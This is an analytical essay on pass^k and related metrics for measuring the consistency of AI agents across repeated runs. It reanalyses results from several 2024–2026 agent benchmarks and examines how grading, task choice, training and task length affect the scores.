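pass^k measures consistency on an identical task, which is different from coping with new wording or broken tools. Gupta varies the three separately in ReliabilityBench. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 96.9% of runs with the original wording but 88.1% after rewording that included irrelevant details and corrections halfway through. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of simple questions released in November 2026, combines repetition with variation. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, group 544 prompts into families of four related prompts and measure whether a model answers consistently across both repeated runs and the prompts in a family. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly but scored only 80.5% to 92.4% on this stricter "family pass^4". Part of that drop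 could come from a prompt that a model gets wrong every time while answering the rest of its family correctly, so family pass^4 can be low even if repeated runs of each prompt always agree. The questions also aren't a random sample of everyday requests, because the designers kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. They limited the test to single answers so that tools and harnesses wouldn't affect the results, which means that it measures the reliability of models rather than agents.

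## Later agent evaluations that report pass^k

Researchers began using pass^k outside customer service within months of its introduction in 2024. They have used it to test agents that rerun scientific code, prepare financial and legal work, analyze factory data and handle everyday errands. Most of these evaluations ran each task three times, so they report pass^3, whereas τ-bench reported values up to pass^32.

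### Reproducing published research

In September 2024, three months after the release of τ-bench, *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' own code. The agent gets a paper's files and has to answer questions about the output, such as the test accuracy of a neural network after a certain round of training. At the hardest level, its only guide is a README file, and it must install the right software, find the command that runs the code and pick the answers out of the results. A program checks the answers, and a run succeeds only if all of them are right.

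The researchers ran their agent three times with each of two OpenAI models and stopped any run that cost more than $4. These are the results at the hardest level, which has 45 test tasks:

| Model | pass^1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.22% (10 tasks) | 31.1% (14 tasks) | 8.89% (4 tasks) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.56% (7 tasks) | 26.7% (12 tasks) | 6.67% (3 tasks) |

Each task is worth 2.2 percentage points, so the two models differ by one task at pass^3. The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-4o's four tasks runs from about 3% to 21%. We can't tell from these figures which model is more reliable.

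The drop within each model is better supported. Siegel and colleagues also report that GPT-4o averaged 21.48% over the three runs, which is 29 successes in 135 attempts. (The 22.22% is probably from just one of the runs.) GPT-4o completed 14 tasks at least once but only four every time. Those four account for 12 of the successes and the other ten tasks for 17, so it completed seven of the ten twice and three once. By the same calculation, GPT-4o-mini completed three tasks three times, four twice and five once.

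The grader could account for a little of GPT-4o's drop. Some scientific code gives slightly different numbers each time, so the researchers reproduced every paper three times by hand, and the grader accepts any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain 19 out of 20 future results. An agent that reproduces such a result correctly would still fail one run in 20, which would limit its pass^3 on that task to about 86%. But only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions have answers that vary, far too few to explain the drop.

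### Professional work in eight runs

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) used many more tasks and runs. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks for Mercor, a company that connects such experts with AI developers. Each task belongs to one of 33 simulated projects, which contain 166 files on average. One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts. The experts estimated that the average task would take a professional 1.8 hours.

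Eight agents each attempted every task eight times. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged each run against about four criteria, and a run succeeded only if it met all of them. The last column below is pass^8 divided by pass^1, which is the share of an agent's successful runs that came from tasks it completed all eight times.

| Model | pass^1 | pass@8 | pass^8 | pass^8 / pass^1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
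| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 26% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 8% |

Vidgen and colleagues write that the agents keep the same rank order as k grows, and take this as a sign that the agents differ little in consistency. The table doesn't quite support either claim. GPT-5 is slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro at pass^1 but ahead of it at pass^8. Rank order is also a weak test of consistency, because most of the agents start several points apart and every commercial agent then loses 10 to 12 points.

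Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 make a better test because their single-run success rates are almost identical. Of the three, Gemini completed the most tasks at least once but the fewest on all eight runs, with 31 against 37 for GPT-5 and 42 for Claude. These pass^8 differences are small, so chance may account for part of them. Three of the published pass^8 scores, including the 13.4%, don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 480, though they would if every task had exactly eight graded runs.

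Errors by the judge could also lower these scores. Experts who checked its verdicts on individual criteria found that it had wrongly failed 4 of the 212 criteria that the agents had met, or 1.9%. At that rate, it would reject about 7.5% of fully correct runs on a task with four criteria. If it made these mistakes independently in each run, an agent that never erred would have a pass^8 of about 54%. The true effect is probably much smaller, because the judge made no mistakes on the experts' own model answers to the 480 tasks.

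### Tools that fail at random

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by pass^3. In 161 of its 300 tasks, the agent operates services such as calendars and databases. In another 101 it works with videos, images or documents, and in the other 38 it advises a simulated client who reveals the important facts only when asked.

Each run gets a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the task the agent completed and how well it recovered from faults. Any forbidden action reduces the score to zero. Programs check facts such as the contents of a file, and a language model judges qualities such as the clarity of a text. A run passes if its score is above 0.75, so an agent can pass without completing the whole task.

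The table shows six of the 14 models on the 199 tasks that all of them attempted, with three runs per task.

| Model | Average score | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 82.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.4% | 82.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% | 82.9% | 57.8% |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 77.0% | 76.4% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 44.4% | 30.7% | 5.5% |

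Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 165 tasks at least once, but Sonnet completed 135 of them every time and Gemini only 115. The two models would be about equally useful to a user who can check the result and try again, but a user who can't would do better with Sonnet. Claude Opus leads Claude Sonnet by only five tasks.

Because the average score includes partial credit, it is not a single-run success rate. The other two columns give a range for that rate. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 140 tasks three times and another 24 once or twice, so its pass^1 must be between 74% and 78%.

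Ye and colleagues also made calls to the simulated services randomly return an error or respond a few seconds late. As they raised the chance of this happening on each call from zero to 60%, pass@3 barely changed, but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models in the main experiment, pass@3 on the service tasks fell from about 81% to 77% and pass^3 from 71% to 57%.

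They conclude that faults damage consistency far more than peak capability. Much of that contrast follows from how the two metrics are defined. If faults lower an agent's success probability on a task from 0.95 to 0.8, pass@3 stays above 99% while pass^3 falls from 86% to 51%. pass@3 barely changes as long as the agent keeps a good chance of success, so a stable pass@3 is weak evidence that the agent copes well with faults. Comparing pass^1 with and without faults would be fairer. Part of the fall may also come from the scoring formula, which deducts points when an agent doesn't recover from a fault.

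The threshold of 0.75 is somewhat arbitrary, but the order of the models doesn't depend much on it. With thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80, the pass^3 ranking had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.89 with the ranking at 0.75, where 1 means an identical order.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent can also fail a task in the same way every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) tests whether agents change course when their own results show that they should. The tasks follow Lean Six Sigma, a method for improving industrial processes that requires certain checks before each analysis.

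In one case, inspectors on an electronics line accept or reject circuit boards by eye. The agent first has to find out whether the inspectors agree with an answer key. If they still disagree with the key after the company has rewritten its criteria, the agent should stop, because any statistics about rejected boards would rest on unreliable judgments. On their first attempt at one version of this task, all 13 agents correctly calculated that the inspectors were still unreliable but then analyzed the rejected boards anyway.

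The benchmark has 97 tasks. In 48 the agent should continue to the end, in 31 it should stop early, and in 18 it should divert to a different analysis. A program compares the record of what the agent calculated with the correct route. Each agent attempted every task three times. Across agents, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%.

On the 18 tasks that require a diversion, pass^3 was zero for 11 of the 13 agents, and the best agent passed two tasks by this measure. In a typical task, a chart shows that a manufacturing process is unstable. The agent should look for the cause but usually goes on to calculate how well the process meets its specifications, which is meaningless for an unstable process. Agents made this mistake in 216 of the 234 first attempts.

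Ten of the 13 agents completed none of the 18 tasks on the first attempt, so their pass^3 had to be zero regardless of the second and third. Peng and colleagues present these zeros as a failure to reproduce the correct route across attempts, but these ten agents failed consistently, with no correct first attempt to reproduce.

The grader fails a run if the agent makes a forbidden calculation, even if the agent warns in its report that the result isn't valid. Experts who read a sample of reports judged that the agent had acted correctly in 50% of the cases where a failed check required it to stop or divert, compared with 17% under the grader's rule.

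When told that stopping early could count as finishing the job, GPT-6 Astra made the right choice at 79% of these points instead of 23%, but its accuracy when it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. The instruction changed most other agents' results much less.

### What a zero can hide

Once several agents score zero, pass^k no longer shows which of them is better. For example, two agents might attempt the 18 diversion tasks three times each, where the first never succeeds and the second has a 30% chance of success on each run of each task. Their pass@3 would also differ, at 0% and 66%. But the second agent's true pass^3 is only 2.7%, so it would also score zero on pass^3 in about 61% of such evaluations.

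In Claw-Eval, Nemotron 3 Super scored 0.0% on pass^3 but 13.2% on pass@3 across the 38 advisory tasks. It completed five of the tasks at least once but none in all three runs, so its pass^3 of zero did not mean it had no ability.

An agent can also score zero on a small set of tasks when its true pass^k is well above zero. If its true pass^3 on tasks of this kind were 15%, it would score zero on a random set of 18 about one time in 20.

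Raising k moves scores closer to zero, which makes weak agents harder to tell apart. In APEX-Agents, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B are less than one percentage point apart at pass^8, but three points apart at pass@8, with Kimi ahead. On difficult tasks, pass^1 or pass^2 separates weak agents better than pass^8, which is most useful for agents that already succeed most of the time.

### Everyday errands in ShellBench

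*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these evaluations, with 53,100 runs between 7 and 20 November 2026. The researchers grouped more than 10 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share, and had developers build 100 tasks from the common types. Each task comes with a cluttered collection of files, some of them outdated or misleading.

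In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for four friends. A saved web page lists a bistro as open, but an email shows that it is closed for a private event that evening. An existing reservation at a Thai restaurant is for the more distant of its two branches. The user also asks which files settled the budget and timing questions. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs succeeded. In 331 runs, the agent failed only because its answer didn't name the required files.

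Programs judge ten of the tasks, and a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judges the other 90. Those 90 tasks have about eight criteria each, and a run must meet every criterion to pass. Some criteria concern safety, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply to a clinic.

Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three runs per task in each setting. They left out only one combination, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the Hermes harness. They ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive model in the study, on 100 tasks in 15 settings, which gave 1,500 sets of three runs. Its pass^3 is the share of those sets in which all three runs succeeded.

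GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5% at pass^1, 75.1% at pass@3 and 48.8% at pass^3. From these three figures we can work out how often it succeeded once or twice. For every 100 sets of three runs, it had 187.5 successes. The 48.8 sets with three successes account for 146.4 of them. The other 41.1 successes belong to the 26.3 sets with one or two, so 14.8 sets had two successes and 11.5 had one. The same calculation works for the average over all 59 combinations of model and harness:

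| Successes in three runs | GPT-6 Astra | Average of all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 48.8% | 28.2% |
| Two | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| One | 11.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.9% | 38.8% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three runs in 48.8% of the sets and on exactly two in 14.8%. A set with two successes counts one-third towards pass^2, so its pass^2 is 48.8% plus a third of 14.8%, or about 54%. After one success on a task, its next run succeeded 86% of the time, and after two successes, 91% of the time. It failed all three runs in about a quarter of the sets, so two more attempts wouldn't have helped a user there. Another quarter had both successes and failures.

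Koc and colleagues describe the variation between runs as small, but they mean variation in the average over all tasks, which typically had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between rounds of runs. Individual tasks were less consistent, and a third of the sets in the table's right-hand column had mixed results. The average varies less because successes and failures on different tasks cancel out. If the runs were independent, this much inconsistency on individual tasks would give an average over 300 runs a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, close to the 2 points observed.

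### How the models compare on ShellBench

These are the results for all 12 models, averaged over harnesses and levels of effort:

| Model | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^3 / pass^1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
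| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7% | 19.4% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 49% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

Both metrics rank the models in mostly the same order, but three neighboring pairs change places. Muse Wonder Full is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on single runs but more than three points behind it at pass^3. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtakes Claude Sonnet 5.5 at pass^3, and GPT-6 Luna overtakes DeepSeek V4 Pro.

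The top three models are 1.1 points apart on single runs and 3.0 points apart at pass^3. With 100 tasks, the standard error of each pass^3 score could be as large as 5 points, so the wider gap isn't strong evidence of a real difference. The difference in cost is clearer, as a run with GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $1.10, about six times as much as one with GPT-6.1 Sol.

The harness had little effect on the average success rate overall, but it could change a model's consistency considerably:

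| Model | Harness | pass^1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Hermes | 64.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 64.7% | 54.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Pi | 61.0% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Code | 63.0% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Pi | 54.6% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Code | 54.1% | 33.3% |

Claude Code is the better harness for Claude Fable 5.2 when measured by pass^1, but Pi is better when measured by pass^3. The most striking case is Gemini 4 Carbon, whose pass^1 is almost the same in two harnesses but whose pass^3 differs by more than eight points.

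The distribution of failures may explain this. In both harnesses, about 13% of Gemini's runs ended without leaving any files. In Pi, its success rate fell from 61% at the lowest effort level to 46% at the highest, while in Claude Code it stayed between 52% and 55%. If Pi's empty runs were mostly at high effort, they would have caused few of the sets at lower effort to fail. Empty runs scattered at random would cause more sets to fail, because if each run had a 13% chance of being empty, about a third of all sets of three would include at least one.

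Koc and colleagues break down the single-run rates by effort level, but not the pass^3 scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5's single-run rate rose from 30% at its lowest effort level to 49% at its highest, and it would be useful to know whether the model also became more consistent.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the judge. Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. Three equally good runs can therefore receive different verdicts. People who graded a sample of individual criteria also disagreed with 16 of the judge's 80 failing verdicts and 12 of its 198 passing ones.

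Scores also depend on how strict the criteria are. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about naming sources and ignoring outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's single-run success rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and GPT-6 Luna's rose from 18.8% to 38.4%. Codex moved from fourth place to first among the harnesses. Koc and colleagues didn't recalculate pass^3, which would also have risen.

### Why scores from different evaluations can't be ranked

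The five evaluations differ in almost everything that affects the score:

| Evaluation | Tasks | k | When a run succeeds | Grader | Highest pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | 45 | 3 | All answers right | Program | 8.9% (GPT-4o) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 8 | All criteria met | Language model | 13.4% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Claw-Eval, tasks all models attempted | 199 | 3 | Score above 0.75 | Programs and language models | 70.4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
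| DMAIC-Bench | 97 | 3 | Correct route followed | Program | 29% |
| ShellBench | 100 | 3 | All criteria met | Language model for 90 tasks, programs for 10 | 48.8% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The scores in the last column can't be used to rank models across evaluations. In these examples, the differences come more from the evaluations than from the models. Claude Opus 4.6 has a pass^3 of 70.4% on Claw-Eval, while its successor Claude Opus 5.5 has 29.4% on ShellBench. GPT-6 Astra reaches 48.8% on ShellBench but at most 29% on DMAIC-Bench. GPT-4o scored just under 25% on τ-bench's retail tasks with k = 8, and only 8.9% on CORE-Bench with k = 3, although a higher k can only lower the score on the same tasks.

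Different values of k are the easiest problem to deal with. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash has a pass^1 of 24.0% and a pass^8 of 13.4%. Its pass^3 must therefore be at least 13.4% and, because the curve flattens as k grows, at most about 20%.

Differences in grading are harder to correct because converting one kind of score into another requires grading the runs again. Claw-Eval passes a run that earns three-quarters of the credit, while APEX-Agents and ShellBench fail a run that misses even one criterion.

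The choice of tasks matters most, and each team chose differently. Siegel and colleagues kept only papers whose code they could run themselves and whose results hardly varied. In DMAIC-Bench, 49 of the 97 tasks require the agent to stop or divert, so an agent that always carries on can succeed on at most the other 48, or 49.5%. With fewer such tasks, most agents would probably look more reliable. The experts who wrote the tasks for APEX-Agents could test them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and make them harder. The two top-ranked models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were not used in this way, so the procedure may have put the three test models at a disadvantage.

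Even scores for the same model on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) runs the APEX-Agents tasks with a different harness from the public leaderboard's. It also uses each provider's default level of reasoning and an older version of the software that the agent operates, while the leaderboard uses the highest level of reasoning and the latest version.

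## What the decay curve reveals and what it leaves out

An agent's pass^k can rise without the agent becoming more consistent. Suppose an agent always completes 40% of a benchmark's tasks, never completes another 40%, and succeeds half the time on each of the remaining 20%. Its pass^1 is 50% and its pass^4 is 41%. A new version also completes half of the tasks the old one never completed, and does so every time. Its pass^1 rises to 70% and its pass^4 to 61%, although it still succeeds only half the time on the same 20% of tasks.

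The main objection to pass^k is that it mixes how capable an agent is with how consistent it is. For example, pass^2 can rise because the agent succeeds more often or because its runs on the same task end the same way more often. If two agents have the same pass^1, the one with the higher pass^2 must be more consistent. But most comparisons involve agents with different pass^1, and researchers have proposed several ways to isolate consistency in those cases.

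### Separating consistency from capability

Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, divide pass^3 by pass^1. They translated τ²-bench into Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin Chinese and ran each task three times with three models. In the most heavily translated setting, the conversation, tool descriptions, policy and database are all in the other language. Average pass^1 fell from 62% in English to 51% in that setting, while the ratio fell only from 0.66 to 0.62. Translation seems to have reduced the agents' ability more than their consistency.

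Ranking the models by this ratio also changes their order. In the fully translated setting, Kimi-K2.5 had the highest pass^1 (61%) but the lowest ratio (0.59, compared with 0.62 for GPT-5-mini and 0.63 for Qwen3-235B). The gaps between these ratios are small given only three runs per task. Qwen3-235B also played the customer, so in its own runs it was talking to a copy of itself, which may have helped it.

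The ratio is the chance that two more runs succeed after one success. (Nguyen and colleagues describe it as the chance that all three runs succeed, but that is pass^3.) The ratio still depends on capability. If an agent has the same success probability p on every task, the ratio is $p^2$, so a more capable agent has a higher ratio.

G-Pass@k, a variant from 2024, instead relaxes the requirement by counting a task as passed if at least a set share of its k runs succeed. It equals pass^k when the share is 100% and pass@k when one success is enough. With a threshold in between, an occasional grading error or server failure need not fail the task, but the score still rises with capability.

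Researchers at Princeton University went further and stopped rewarding success altogether. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define outcome consistency as the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over the tasks, using the observed success rate as p. A task scores 1 if its runs all end the same way and close to 0 if they split evenly. Expanding the square gives

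$$(2p-1)^2 = 1-4(p-p^2)$$

and averaging over the tasks gives

$$\text{outcome consistency} = 1-4\,(\text{pass}^1-\text{pass}^2)$$

Outcome consistency therefore contains no information beyond the first two points of the decay curve. It measures the drop between them, which is half the chance that two runs of a task have different outcomes.

The table compares these measures for five invented agents, with k = 4:

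| Agent | pass^1 | pass^4 | At least 3 of 4 succeed | pass^4 / pass^1 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every run | 0% | 0% | 0% | undefined | 1 |
| p = 0.1 on every task | 10% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.001 | 0.64 |
| p = 0.5 on every task | 50% | 6% | 31% | 0.125 | 0 |
| p = 0.9 on every task | 90% | 66% | 95% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Always completes the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

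Of these metrics, only outcome consistency treats success and failure alike, so the agents with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 get the same score. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score. This is correct for a measure of consistency, but the metric is not enough on its own for choosing an agent.

The measure is also too high when there are few runs. If p is 0.5 on every task, the true value is 0, but five runs per task give 0.2 on average because the observed success rates vary by chance. This bias shrinks every gap between agents by a fifth but doesn't change their expected order. An evaluator can remove it by calculating pass^1 and pass^2 with the counting formula and using them in the identity.

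### Thirteen agents on 26 airline tasks

Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a dashboard for the 26 airline tasks without known faults, reports accuracy and outcome consistency for 13 agents. The agents rank quite differently on the two measures. One with 32.1% accuracy has the second-highest consistency, 0.69, while another with 78.5% accuracy has a consistency of only 0.50.

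All 13 consistency values equal, to two decimals, a whole number of tasks divided by 26. For example, 0.77 is 20/26 and 0.50 is 13/26. The squared formula would rarely give such values, so the dashboard apparently reports the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. The dashboard may still use an older calculation, since Rabanser and colleagues thank several readers for spotting a mistake in the outcome consistency of an earlier version of their paper.

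If this reading is right, the figures also put limits on pass^5. The agent with 65.4% accuracy had only eight tasks on which all runs ended alike, so its pass^5 is at most 8/26, or 31%. The agent with 59.2% accuracy succeeded in 77 of 130 runs. Nine of its tasks had mixed results and can account for at most 36 of those successes. The other 41 must come from tasks with five successes each, so there are at least nine such tasks and pass^5 is at least 35%. The same reasoning gives the other ranges:

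| Accuracy | Tasks on which all five runs ended alike | Possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 20 | 65–77% |
| 78.5% | 13 | 38–50% |
| 65.4% | 8 | 12–31% |
| 59.2% | 17 | 35–50% |
| 32.1% | 18 | 8–23% |

On pass^5, the agent with 59.2% accuracy beats the one with 65.4% and may match the one with 78.5%. With 13 agents to compare on 26 tasks, some pairs like these will arise by chance, so the same agents may not rank this way on other tasks.

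The last row shows why agreement between runs is a poor guide on its own. All of that agent's runs had the same outcome on 18 tasks, but on at least 12 of those tasks every run failed, so its high consistency comes mostly from repeated failure.

### Did reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues examined whether agents had become more reliable as models improved over two years. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at 0 wherever the provider allowed users to set it.

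The paper's overall reliability score averages three parts. Consistency covers outcomes, the sequence of actions and the resources used. Robustness is the share of accuracy that survives reworded instructions, tool failures and changed data formats. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. The paper reports that accuracy rose substantially while reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and almost zero on GAIA.

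Part of this gap comes from the scales. On the airline dashboard, the agent with 32.1% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.69, and the agent with 83.1% has 0.88. Reliability starts so high that it has little room to rise. Most models also scored close to the maximum on tool failures and changed formats, so two of the three robustness measures could hardly improve.

Outcome consistency can also stay flat because it is as high for consistent failure as for consistent success. If an agent's success probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on every task, its outcome consistency is 0.36 before and after, and lower in between, while its pass^2 rises from 4% to 64%. Both measures describe the agent correctly, but pass^2 is more useful to a company that needs the work done.

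Rabanser and colleagues also report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Smaller models may also be consistent because there are more tasks they always fail. Publishing how many tasks each model always passes and how many it always fails would distinguish between these explanations.

One objection they discuss is that a sufficiently capable agent makes a separate measure of reliability redundant. This is true near 100% accuracy. For a given accuracy m, outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2m-1)^2$, which is 0.96 at 99% accuracy. At 80% the minimum is only 0.36, so agents with that accuracy can still differ greatly in consistency. The study's better-supported finding is that current agents are still at accuracies where such differences are possible. Even the most accurate agent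 on the airline dashboard passed some runs and failed others on six of the 26 tasks.

Khanal and colleagues dismiss the Princeton work as theoretical and lacking empirical validation at scale. The Princeton work tested 15 models with five runs per task, which is hard to reconcile with that description, although the customer-service part is small.

### One model before and after training

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, making the behavior that led to them more likely. Its effect on the decay curve depends on which tasks improve. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained and tested agents on simulated office and customer-service work at five companies, including a hotel group, a car insurer and a bank. The test has 507 tasks with 20 runs each, enough to estimate pass^20.

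Their results for untrained models show how much a long curve can add to pass^1. Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine percentage points at pass^1 (66.5% against 57.4%) but by 30 points at pass^20 (47.5% against 17.6%). Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model than Kimi-K3, has a pass^1 of 51.7%, a pass@20 of 89.4% and a pass^20 of 10.9%. It therefore succeeded on some of the 20 runs and failed on others for more than three-quarters of the tasks.

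Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 other tasks in the same environment. Its pass^1 on the test rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, ahead of Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra (58.3%).

Milletarì and Kundu compare the two versions in more detail in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. They find no statistically significant difference at pass@5, and the pass@20 scores were almost the same. The trained model scored higher at pass^5 and pass^20, but they show these results only in a chart and don't claim that the increases are significant. They conclude that training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes do.

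The objection about capability applies here too, because a higher pass^1 tends to raise pass^20 even if the model is no steadier. But the difference between pass@20 and pass^20 is the share of tasks with mixed results in 20 runs. If pass^20 rose while pass@20 stayed the same, that share fell, so the trained model was more consistent by this measure.

The stable pass@20 is weaker evidence that training taught the model nothing new. A task with p = 0.3 already has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in 20 runs, so raising its p to 0.8 has no visible effect on pass@20. Pass@20 also started at 89.4%, so only about one task in ten could still raise it.

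The choice of training tasks also favored this result. Li and colleagues first measured how often the untrained model succeeded on each candidate task. They discarded tasks on which it probably succeeded less than 8% of the time and those on which it succeeded at least 90% of the time. During training, the model made eight attempts at each task. Groups of attempts that all ended alike were replaced, because training relies on the contrast between better and worse attempts. The model therefore practiced mostly on tasks it could already complete sometimes. The results support using reinforcement learning to raise pass^k, but they don't rule out that it can also extend the range of tasks a model can complete.

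The averages also hide tasks that got worse. Across the five companies in Milletarì and Kundu's results, the observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of these changes are noise, since each rate comes from only 20 runs, but 164 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 25. A developer who promises customers that a particular request will work needs to check that request after training, even if every average has improved.

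### Longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested how success changes with task length. They used 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four length categories. The shortest tasks would take a person up to five minutes and the longest at least two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 usable runs.

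In the simpler harness, the average single-run success rate was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on the longest. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. The average partial-credit score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

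Results on short tasks were a poor guide to results on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B completed 74.7% and 75.8% of the shortest tasks, but 54.5% and 34.3% of the longest.

Khanal and colleagues define a "reliability decay curve" as pass^k plotted against task length, but the curves in the paper show single-run success, and the pass^k results are only in the released data. Pass^k can't be calculated from the printed averages. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 79.8% of the longest tasks, so its pass^3 there could be anywhere from 51% to 79.8%. The paper shows that success falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't show that consistency also falls.

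It also claims that success falls faster than geometrically. If every step is equally risky, a task with four times as many steps has the fourth power of the original success rate. Khanal and colleagues use that factor of four to compare the shortest tasks with the long ones and give Qwen3 30B as an example. The same calculation for all ten models gives a different picture:

| Model | Shortest tasks | Geometric prediction for long tasks | Observed on long tasks |
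|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 43% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 30% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than the geometric prediction. Several differences are within the margin of error, but the table does not generally support a faster decline. On medium tasks, with a factor of two, six models fell below the prediction, one by only a fraction of a point.

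The table doesn't prove that the decline is slower either. The prediction raises an average to the fourth power, and the result is too low when tasks differ in difficulty. Models could therefore exceed the prediction even if success on every task declined geometrically. The long tasks are also different tasks rather than longer versions of the short ones.

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster because errors at different steps are positively correlated, but for a fixed error rate per step, positive correlation makes success fall more slowly. If each of two steps fails 10% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when the failures are independent and 90% when the steps always fail together. A faster decline requires an error rate that rises as the run goes on. Zhao considered that possibility for METR's data but couldn't separate it from tasks becoming harder.

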